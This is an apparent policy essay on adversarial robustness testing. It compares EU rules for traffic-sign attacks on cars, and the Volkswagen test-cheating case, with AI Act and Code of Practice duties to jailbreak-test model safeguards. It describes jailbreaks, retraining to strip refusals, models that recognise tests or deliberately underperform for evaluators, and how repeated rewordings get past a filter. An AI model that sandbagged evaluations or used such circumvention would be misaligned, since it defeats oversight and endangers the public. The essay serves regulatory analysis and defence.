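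The 6.67% and 97% figures come from studies that used different cars and different attacks with opposite goals. Wang's team tried to make the car miss a sign that was there, while Ma's team tried to make it report a sign that was not. The higher figure therefore does not mean that cars became easier to fool between the two studies.

### Why laboratory results often failed to carry over

Researchers usually test an attack on a sign classifier by counting the share of video frames that the classifier gets wrong, but this differs from what a driver sees. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, a new speed limit appeared on the display only as the car passed the sign, and in Car 2 a stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed it. The team suspected that the cars were storing signs they had detected. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for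 up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there.

Such storage makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to add one. Suppose a car has six independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time must work all six times, which has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A false sign that is detected only 10% of the time needs to work once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Real detections are not independent, since a sticker that works at 10 metres will probably work at 11, but the direction of the effect is the same. Wang and colleagues found a large effect when they recalculated older results. One hiding attack that fooled a research model in 56.8% of frames, averaged over distance, had a success rate of only 6.6% once they allowed for storage. Another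 fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. A false sign by the same inventors had scored lower than that second hiding attack by the usual frame count, but its success rate was 87.6% once storage was included.

Storage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Car 1 stores nothing and resisted all six attacks, while Car 2 stores stop signs but missed one under two of the attacks. Wang and colleagues call storage one potential major factor. Another possible explanation is that the manufacturers' models differ from the academic detectors the team used to make its stickers. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the software is closed.

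Later steps in a driving system, such as tracking objects over time, planning a path, steering and braking, may also compensate for a misread frame. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could leave the behaviour of a complete driving system unchanged. It also cites a counterexample in which patches on the road surface pushed a lane-centring system out of its lane before a driver could react.

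In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) shine an infrared torch, whose light people cannot see, through a printed film onto a traffic sign. A camera without an infrared filter picks up the pattern. The equipment costs less than $50, and they report success rates of up to 100% in physical experiments, some of them from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They informed Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others. However, they assume an attacker who can read the classifier's output probabilities, for instance through a debug interface. An ordinary owner sees only the final sign on the dashboard, so these success rates may not hold for production cars.

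Zimmer and colleagues also doubt that maps would protect a car. If the camera reads 20 km/h where the map lists 80, they expect the car to brake. The car with the cross-check would ignore the camera, because the difference exceeds 20 mph, but it would also ignore a genuine temporary limit of 20 km/h at roadworks. A measure against false signs can therefore create a new safety problem, which an inspector who tests only with attacks would miss.

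Outsiders can rarely test whether anyone would get hurt, which matters most. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) explains that its researchers built a simulator for an open-source driving system instead of testing on the road because road tests take a lot of time and money, and an attack that might cause a crash endangers the people in the car. A technical service with a closed track and the maker's cooperation would have fewer of these problems.

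### Four levels of concreteness

Because laboratory results carry over unevenly, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, several of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose sorting attacks into four levels by how close they have come to real road conditions.

| Level | What researchers or attackers have shown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The attack works on a type of AI model that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task | Fooling a face detector |
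| II | It works on a task that matters for driving | Fooling a traffic-sign classifier on a computer |
| III | It works on a vehicle or similar test platform under safe conditions | The stop sign that Car 2 overlooked |
| IV | It affects a vehicle in ordinary traffic | No confirmed malicious case in their overview |

Most of the attacks in their 2024 overview are at level II. The results of McAfee and of Ma and colleagues belong at level III, as do the two successes of Wang and colleagues. An attack need not go through the levels in order, since a criminal might find a weakness in a car that no laboratory has studied.

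The scale helps an authority decide which research to take seriously, and it would have discouraged anyone from treating the 89.8% figure as a fact about cars. But it is coarse. It places a small laboratory vehicle and a production car at the same level III, and it ranks an attack that succeeded once as high as one that succeeded in thirty passes. It also does not record failures. The 28 combinations that had no effect are among the most informative results in this field, and an authority that collected only level III successes would miss them.

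The wider literature on vehicle attacks has the same problem. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to assessing threats to vehicle electronics, examines ten published attacks on components, all of which succeeded. It notes that the set excludes implementations that would have resisted attack. Researchers who fail to break a control unit seldom publish, so such a collection can't be used to estimate how many production units are vulnerable.

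### Has the gap cost anything?

Regulators are arguably right to leave adversarial perception alone for now. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that people generally assume real incidents with vehicle cameras are accidents. They cite a Tesla that crashed into a truck, but consider the cause probably benign. They add that many AI engineers see adversarial examples more as a performance problem than a security problem, and that conventional security flaws seem more common in practice.

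Those flaws can be serious. *GARAGE* (2026), a study of automated attack analysis, uses four well-documented cases as its benchmark. Researchers reached the internal network of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection, and others broke into the systems of a Nissan Leaf over Bluetooth, a BMW i3 through several routes including USB, and a Mercedes-Benz through its entertainment system. The Jeep's maker recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in 2015. One attack in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, carried out under conditions like those of a garage workbench, defeated the password check of a control unit made in 2019. Another compromised three subsystems in the main computer of an electric car.

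A carmaker with a limited number of security engineers has good reason to secure the mobile connection before defending against tape on road signs. A flaw in that connection may let one person attack many cars remotely, whereas a sign has to be altered in person and affects only the cars that pass it. Thieves can also sell a car they have opened electronically, but there is no obvious way to profit from making a car misread a speed limit. On this view, the list of threats in UN Regulation No. 155, which consists largely of intrusions, reflects sensible priorities.

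Few people would find perception attacks, because nobody has to look for them. A doctored sign may leave nothing unusual in the car's records, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues say such attacks are challenging to investigate. They warn that undetectable attacks let attackers escape penalties, particularly when the effect on the car's driving is not severe.

The lack of known incidents is stronger evidence if investigators would recognise most attacks. Suppose they would recognise one perception attack in twenty. If there had been ten attacks, the chance that all ten had been mistaken for accidents or gone unnoticed would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a hundred attacks, it would be about 0.6%. So even if investigators are bad at recognising attacks, the record is good evidence that attacks have not been frequent, but poor evidence that there have been none. It is also a poor guide to the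 future, because drivers have been correcting the car's mistakes, and driverless vehicles will have no driver to do this.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, assess the risk for these more automated cars using the standard method for rating security risks, which combines an attack's impact with its feasibility. For a sticker that makes the perception system see an empty road where there is a vehicle, they rate the impact as high because it could cause a crash, the feasibility as medium because the attacker needs to get physically close, and the overall risk as high. These ratings are expert judgements, and a manufacturer who pointed to the absence of incidents could rate the same sticker lower. Regulation No. 155 leaves the initial rating to the manufacturer, so this difference in judgement can decide whether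 anyone tests the car against stickers.

Adversarial attacks on perception seem to have done little harm so far, and conventional weaknesses probably deserve most of the effort. But a small programme of adversarial testing is still better justified than none, because the tests can be quick. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car, and they found that Car 2 could overlook a stop sign.

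They then told all the manufacturers and agreed not to reveal which cars they had tested. Such agreements are common in security research and give a maker time to repair a fault. But because of this one, the owner of a Car 2, and any authority outside the agreement, can learn from the published study only that the car is one of five named models. An authority that had done the same test itself could have demanded a remedy.

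### An audit by independent attackers

Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose to fill this gap with the independent white-box audit mentioned earlier. The auditors would check whether the model's design is sound, how robust the model is within the vehicle, and whether any defences work.

The auditors would first choose a threat model, including what an attacker may change. They might limit the number of altered pixels to represent graffiti on a sign, or limit how much any pixel may change to represent an almost invisible alteration. They would then run suitable attacks, some to produce any wrong answer and others to produce a particular one, such as a yield sign in place of a stop sign. They would report why they chose each attack, its settings, and the system's accuracy with and without the attack.

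It would also include sanity checks to reveal a badly executed attack. For example, if the auditors allow larger changes to the image, the attack should succeed more often, and with very large changes the model should do no better than guessing. If either doesn't happen, the attack is probably broken and the good result is not evidence of robustness. These checks would help a vehicle authority even in its present role, since an inspector could ask for them when a maker's test report contains no successful attacks.

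The auditors would repeat the work after a significant model update or an advance in attack methods, and they would keep their tests secret. Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect makers to tune their models to any attack they know is coming, as they can with the published procedures of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The danger is greater with adversarial attacks because few ready-made ones exist. Most tools concentrate on image classification, and the largest software library the researchers surveyed contained 41 evasion attacks at the end of 2023, all of which a maker could run before the audit.

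Wang's results suggest that the order of testing matters. Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention that auditors can either test every component in isolation and then assemble them, or test the whole vehicle and examine components only if it fails. An audit of the sign classifier alone would have overstated the danger of hidden signs and understated that of false ones, because the storage happens elsewhere in the system. White-box access to the classifier is still valuable for designing the attack, but the result that counts is the car's behavior.

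The proposal also has an unsolved problem, which its authors acknowledge. Scientists have not agreed on a threat model for autonomous cars that would determine which changes an attacker may make. One auditor could allow four small stickers and another a picture as large as the sign, so two careful auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same car. A manufacturer could reasonably object to losing an approval because of a secret test with an unannounced limit. Vehicle regulators faced a similar conflict between fair notice and unpredictable testing once before, after the industry's largest scandal over a predictable test.

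### The diesel emissions case

For many years, cars in the European Union took their emissions test on rollers in a laboratory. The driver followed a fixed speed profile that lasted just under 20 minutes and covered about 11 kilometres. The American test also prescribed the speed for every second. Fixed speeds made results repeatable, but they also made the test easy to recognise, because the car covered a known distance in a known time and nobody turned the steering wheel.

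Volkswagen used this in its diesel cars. According to the violation notice that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the engine software evaluated the steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) analysed the software and found stored curves of distance against time that matched official test cycles. The software kept the exhaust treatment fully active while a journey stayed close to one of these curves, then switched to settings that emitted far more nitrogen oxides once the journey departed from them. Full treatment used more fuel or more of the urea solution that some diesel cars carry, so the deception saved money and spared customers inconvenience. Some AI models can also recognise a test without being programmed to do so.

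The approval tests could not reveal this, however precisely a laboratory carried them out. The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, who fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on public roads in California. They published the results in May 2014. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both Volkswagens met the limit when the California Air Resources Board tested them on rollers. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road except on a hilly rural route, so diesel engines did not inevitably exceed it.

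These measurements did not prove deception. A technical fault or unusual driving could also have raised emissions, and Volkswagen offered such explanations. It recalled cars in December 2014 for a software repair. The Californian authority tested repaired cars and found that the problem persisted, and the regulators then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained why. The university researchers had supplied the decisive measurement, but getting an answer required an authority that could withhold approval. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, having sold about half a million affected cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

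The European Union changed both the test and what happens after it. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The tester drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways, carrying portable instruments. Traffic and weather differ on every drive, so there is no fixed speed curve for software to match. The limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars remained 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the rules at first allowed 168 milligrams on the road, 2.1 times the limit. Lawmakers later reduced this allowance in several steps.

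From September 2020, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the type-approval law, added tests of vehicles already on the market. Each member state must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. The European Commission can run its own tests and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a vehicle must meet the same requirements in these market surveillance tests as at approval, but the methods may differ considerably. This freedom of method is the main risk for a maker that has optimised a car for the approval procedure.

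Nitrogen oxide emissions fell sharply after the reform. A 2014 study by the International Council on Clean Transportation found that modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre tested 19 cars, including some from before and some from after the reform, for *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions of the real-driving emissions test* (2019). The newer diesels stayed within the allowance of 168 milligrams per kilometre on drives that met the rules for the road test. The sample was small and the allowance generous, but the difference from the earlier cars is too large for either to explain.

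The same tests showed what manufacturers could still neglect. The official road test measured carbon monoxide but set no limit for it, and carbon monoxide emissions rose by up to 7.5 times when the researchers drove more dynamically. Some petrol engines of a type not covered by the particle limit emitted many particles. The road test also covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so manufacturers can still design the exhaust treatment to work best within that range.

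The laboratory test still decides a car's official carbon dioxide figure, and emissions on the road can be much higher. The European Commission reported in 2024, using data from fuel meters in cars first registered in 2021, that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more on the road than in the official test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times the official figure, mainly because owners charged them and drove them on electricity much less than the test procedure assumed. This gap arose without any need for software that recognised the test, because a large battery lowered the official figure whether or not the owner charged it.

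A similar reform for attacks on perception could include unannounced methods and tests of cars bought on the open market. The emissions reform worked, however, because regulators already agreed on what to measure. Instruments can measure nitrogen oxides in milligrams per kilometre on any road, so testers could keep the route unpredictable and still give makers fair notice of the limit. Adversarial robustness has no such measure, since a more inventive tester will get a worse result from the same car. If a market surveillance authority made a car miss a stop sign, it would have no limit to compare the result with. It would have to argue that the maker had failed to protect the car against a relevant risk, and the maker could answer that no reasonable attacker would go to such trouble.

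## What the AI Act makes providers test and record

Regulation No. 155 allows an authority to attack a car but requires it only to check that documented measures are present. The AI Act makes testing by attack compulsory, but assigns it to the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Article 55(1)(a), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks.

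The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It also covers a company that sells the model only inside its own product, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats as placing the model on the market.

### The wording of the duty

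Model evaluation is a broad term that covers both virology quizzes and jailbreaks. It applies to the model, but the filter on a chatbot's answers is usually a separate program. On a literal reading, a provider could attack the bare model, learn that it can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and never attack the filter meant to keep that explanation from users. The stated aim of mitigating risk counts against this reading, because a provider that has not tested the filter does not know whether it has mitigated the risk.

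"Standardised protocols" let a regulator compare models. Some standard tests already exist, such as AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers twelve categories of hazard (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*). But standard tests fit poorly with adversarial testing, because a provider can tune its model to a test it knows, as car makers did with the emissions cycle. The "state of the art" wording works against such tuning, because an attack that every provider has already trained against is no longer state of the art.

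The provider must both conduct the testing and document it, so a test plan alone is not enough. Regulation No. 155 already requires vehicle makers to test whether their security measures work, but it does not use the word "adversarial", as the AI Act does.

The duty covers only systemic risks. These are risks specific to the most capable models that can spread at scale and that have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The duty therefore covers a jailbreak that gets a model to plan an attack on a power grid, but not one that gets it to swear.

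Article 55 does not specify who attacks the model, with what access, for how long, or what result is good enough. One employee who spends an afternoon pasting old jailbreaks into a chat window has done adversarial testing in the ordinary sense of the term. To object, a regulator would have to argue that the testing did not reflect the state of the art.

Annex XI lists the technical documentation that a provider must keep. For models with systemic risk, this includes the evaluation strategies and results and, "where applicable", a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing. The annex does not make external testing compulsory. It also does not expressly require providers to record which attacks succeeded, although the evaluation results should include them.

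### The Code of Practice and its legal status

Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available. Harmonised standards are European technical standards adopted at the Commission's request, and a provider that complies with one is presumed to conform with the law. The current Code dates from 10 July 2025. Independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

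*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the Code's chapter on safety and security, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. The law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* overview suggests that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance, but Article 55 attaches that presumption to harmonised standards. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, can therefore still check whether a signatory complies.

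The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few that provide the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta is not on the list; it announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

A provider that has not signed the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. UGGC Avocats report that the Commission has announced stricter controls for such companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from these requests that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. If that is right, the Office will assess Meta against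 the Code too.

Harmonised standards are late across the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed, partly because of these delays, the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes recruitment software. They left the duties for general-purpose models in force. No harmonised standard for Article 55 seems to exist as of late 2026, so the "standardised protocols" still have no official definition and the Code is the most detailed guide to what the duty means.

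### What a provider does before release

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces risk and roughly corresponds to a car maker's CSMS documents. It then completes the steps below before putting a model on the market. Some steps require an attempt to defeat a safeguard, while others require only a description.

| Step | Duty | Attempt or description |
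|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (Measures 2.1 and 2.2) | List systemic risks and write scenarios for them | Description |
| Evaluate the model (Measure 3.2, Appendix 3.2) | Draw out what the model can do at its most capable | Attempt, but directed at the model's abilities |
| Set acceptance criteria (Measure 4.1) | Define and justify how much risk is acceptable | Description |
| Apply safeguards (Measure 5.1) | Make them "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | A required property, with no test attached |
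| Test the safeguards (Appendix 3.3) | Assess how well they work, including under attack | Attempt |
| Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.5) | Give the AI Office results, samples and reasons | Description of the attempts and the safeguards |
| Update (Measure 7.6) | Revise the report when its reasoning no longer holds | Description, sometimes after a new attempt |

Every signatory must consider four risks, whatever its own analysis finds: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The Code's list of risk sources also includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". The vehicle regulation's list of threats omits tape on road signs, so a car maker can overlook that attack more easily than an AI provider can overlook jailbreaks.

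The scenarios determine how strong the later attack must be, because Appendix 3.2 requires testers to match the skills of the "misuse actors" in the relevant scenario. A provider whose scenario describes a curious student therefore sets itself a weaker test than one whose scenario describes a trained biologist with a laboratory.

Samwald and colleagues are much more precise about attackers who might steal the model. They describe an outside group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This description is nearly the complete threat model that a robustness claim needs. The Code has no such definition for people who try to jailbreak the model, so each provider writes its own.

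In the evaluation step, testers try to find out what the model can do when nothing restrains it. They may retrain it, give it tools and more computing time, or use a "helpful-only" version without refusal training. They must minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming. All this can take great effort without testing any safeguard. Measure 3.2 lists red teaming only as one example of a method, alongside question sets and simulations, but some open-ended testing is compulsory.

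The provider then compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. These must include measurable tiers of capability for each of the four risks, and a safety margin that allows for users circumventing the safeguards. The Code sets no figures, and experience with voluntary commitments suggests that companies left to themselves choose vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The study graded documents, so a low score does not prove that a company tested badly, but it does mean that an outsider could rarely tell whether the company had kept its commitments.

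Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they may use such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, objects that providers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must justify in detail why they consider the risk acceptable, explain how they decided to proceed, and keep records, which the AI Office can request, of "key decisions" in the assessment. But their report has no heading specifically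 for why the attackers stopped when they did.

How strong the safeguards must be also depends on how the provider releases the model. If it publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the safeguards have to withstand retraining as well as jailbreaks. A safeguard is "sufficiently robust" if the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria that the provider wrote, so the term has no independent measure.

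### The rules for attacking a safeguard

Appendix 3.3, the Code's most important rule for evidence of robustness, requires evaluations to assess how well safeguards work, "including under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking and retraining as examples. Testers must use techniques that are at least state of the art. They must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

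The amount of testing depends on how much the provider relies on the safeguard. If even the helpful-only version of a model can't give useful help with a weapon, the filter on weapons questions matters little and a brief test is enough. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it gives a provider a reason to understate what its model can do, since a lower estimate also means less work on safeguards. The safeguard testing can therefore be adequate only if the model's abilities are tested honestly.

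Three general standards apply to every evaluation in the full assessment. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. Providers can support it with large samples and repeated runs using weaker and stronger prompts. External validity means the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others could obtain the same result. A tester who improvises attacks can meet this standard by recording every input, so it does not require fixed question lists.

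Testers must have adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its internal activations, gradients and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also have enough computing power, engineering support and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, whereas Italian vehicle testers have at most seven days.

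The required qualifications are weaker on one point, because they do not include a record of successful attacks. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and it can demonstrate either with a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' relevant work. The Code also leaves the incentive to succeed mostly to the company. It lists incentives and independence that encourage staff to assess risks without bias among the signs of a healthy risk culture, but it does not require a reward for a successful attack. A team with all the prescribed access and time may still know that a serious finding would delay its employer's launch.

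### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Partly for that reason, Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the provider's own team. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider, and must receive adequate access, information and time. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder for the provider to patch only the attacks they tried and then claim the problem is solved.

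It is less clear whether the outside evaluators have to attack a safeguard. They must conduct evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes the rule on testing safeguards under attack. But a provider could argue that the appendix applies to the evaluations as a whole, so it may hire outsiders to measure the model's knowledge of virology while its own staff test the filter. The AI Office would have to reject that reading if it wanted independent evidence of robustness.

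One of the two cases in which a provider can do without external evaluators is when it searches early for qualified ones and fails to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception made sense when few organisations could do the work, but it becomes harder to justify as the field grows. In July 2026, experts from 19 organisations attended an AI Office workshop on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first information requests also covered external evaluations.

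The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies only if the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario, the model scores no higher than the reference on simple benchmarks apart from negligible or immaterial differences, and no known difference between the two, including in safeguards, could materially raise the risk. This exception means a provider doesn't have to repeat a full external evaluation for every minor release.

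The exception is weak for robustness. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, and two models with equal scores may differ greatly in how easily a user can jailbreak them. The condition about known differences does not help if nobody has attacked the new safeguard. Models that were on the market before the Code was published can also serve as references without having gone through its full assessment, if the signatory knows them well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

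Small increases could also add up. Suppose each new version scores 2% higher than the last and the provider treats the difference as immaterial. After five versions, the score has risen by about 10% (1.02⁵ ≈ 1.10). If each version completes the remaining steps and becomes the reference for the next, none of them needs an external evaluation. The text does not expressly forbid this, although a reviewer could object that the accumulated increase is a reasonable ground for doubt.

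After release, Measure 3.5 also requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Researchers who want to publish a successful jailbreak have an incentive to find one, and employees may lack that incentive. But the provider chooses the evaluators by its own criteria, nobody has to attack a safeguard, and a model that counts as similarly safe is exempt from this requirement too.

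### The Model Report

The provider gathers its results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it must give to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, it may accept an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The provider needs to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

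The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, how the testers obtained and scored them, and what access and resources the testers had. It must compare the risk the model poses with safeguards in place to the risk it poses at its most capable. It must also describe how each safeguard meets the robustness requirement and what its limitations are. The provider must include reports by external evaluators where confidentiality allows. A provider that used no external evaluators must justify their absence.

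Providers must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs with each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss a rare failure. If an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, the chance that none of the five shows a success is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The AI Office may request more than five, and with 150 samples the chance falls to about 5%. The provider must also include any exchange that "materially" informs the understanding of a risk, so it could hardly leave out a jailbreak that produced instructions for a weapon.

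These are demanding requirements for a description and much stricter than the illustrative list that vehicle authorities use for test reports. But most of what the AI Office receives is still the provider's own account. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

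The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. These grounds can include a change to the model, a near miss or an advance in evaluation methods. The provider must also submit an update at least every six months for its most capable models. There are some exceptions, including one for models whose capabilities, tendencies and uses have not changed. This exception suits safeguards poorly, because an unchanged filter becomes weaker when somebody publishes a new way around it. The general duty to update still applies, but it depends on the provider noticing the new attack and accepting that it matters.

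### The least a provider could file

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that saves money and complies with the letter of a law but runs against its purpose. The paper discusses ways to escape the AI Act's scope or its stricter categories. A company that accepts that the Act applies could try something similar by filing as little as possible.

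Suppose a provider has a model whose helpful-only version gives real assistance with growing dangerous viruses. The provider relies on a filter that checks each answer and blocks the harmful ones. Its Model Report has an entry under every relevant heading.

| Heading | What the provider files |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A person without scientific training asks the chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus. |
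| Acceptance criterion | The filter must block at least 95% of attempts in the test. |
| Test under attack | Testers combined 20 harmful questions with ten jailbreaks that were public before the engineers built the filter. It blocked 198 of the 200 attempts. |
| Team and resources | Two employees with relevant doctorates had 20 business days and full access to the model. |
| External evaluation | None. A public call open for 20 business days found no qualified evaluator. |
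| Limitations | New jailbreaks may reduce the filter's effectiveness. |
| Samples | Five random attempts, all blocked. |

The samples add almost nothing to the filing's reassuring 99% figure, because five attempts chosen at random from these 200 would miss both failures about 95% of the time.

A reviewer's clearest objection would be to the test methods. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. Ten old jailbreaks, which the engineers may well have used to build the filter, fall far short of that standard. The Code does not explicitly require an adaptive attacker, but a reviewer could argue that current research on attacks makes one necessary. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, and a fixed grid of 20 questions and ten jailbreaks does not qualify.

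The scenario is also too narrow. The Code's description of biological risk includes both making it easier for new malicious actors to start and increasing the harm that malicious actors can do. The scenarios should therefore include a trained biologist, and the testers would then have to match what such a person could get out of the model.

The provider also has to explain the two failures. If the same jailbreak caused both, it succeeded on 2 of 20 questions, a rate of 10% compared with 1% overall. A user who tried ten rewordings, each with an independent 10% chance, would get past the filter at least once about 65% of the time. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to consider how far users can circumvent the filter, and both exchanges probably belong in the report because they help readers understand the risk.

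The 95% criterion would have permitted ten failures in 200 attempts. Measure 4.1 requires the provider to explain why meeting its criterion keeps the risk acceptable, with a margin for error, but the filing does not. A reviewer can also ask when the provider began looking for outside evaluators, whom it contacted, and how not having any changed its conclusion, since the Code requires it to take the resulting uncertainty into account.

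The Code calls for testing that is "appropriate" and proportionate to the risk. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and all its measures are to be read in light of that purpose. A provider that addresses every heading in its filing but does not test the filter seriously is therefore open to challenge under the text of the Code, even if it argues that its testing was appropriate and proportionate.

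A somewhat better filing would be harder to challenge. Suppose the provider adds a trained biologist to the scenarios, tries 40 recent jailbreaks, lets its team improvise for a week, reports that the filter blocked 97% of attempts, and explains in two pages why that is enough. The reviewer may suspect that a more determined team would have found a universal jailbreak, but the Code sets no minimum number of attempts or hours of attack and no maximum success rate for attacks. To show that the team should have tried harder, the reviewer would need the results of another attack.

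## What the Commission can check, beside the vehicle authority

The European Commission can get those results by attacking the model itself. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it, through the AI Office, to demand information from a provider, evaluate a model, require changes and impose fines. The Commission could use any of these powers on a provider that reports that its filter blocked 97% of attempts to get help with dangerous viruses.

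### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation a provider must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. According to Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For the virus filter, the Office could ask for every input the provider's team tried during its week of improvised attacks, the model's answers, and the reason the team stopped. The Office would learn more from this log than from the 97% figure if, for example, the team had run out of ideas on the second day, or had found a promising attack on the last afternoon and had no time to pursue it.

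The threat of a fine makes the log more trustworthy, but it doesn't improve the testing. The Commission could still receive an accurate record of a feeble attempt by two employees.

The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes how the panel can prompt the Commission to use its powers. If a third of its members agree, the panel can seek information about a model through the Commission. By simple majority, it can issue a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or should be classed as having systemic risk. After an alert, the Commission may request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures. A panel member who discovered a way past the virus filter could therefore start a formal process if enough colleagues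 agreed.

### The Commission's own evaluation

Under Article 92, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the Commission may evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert, so it does not have to wait for one. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

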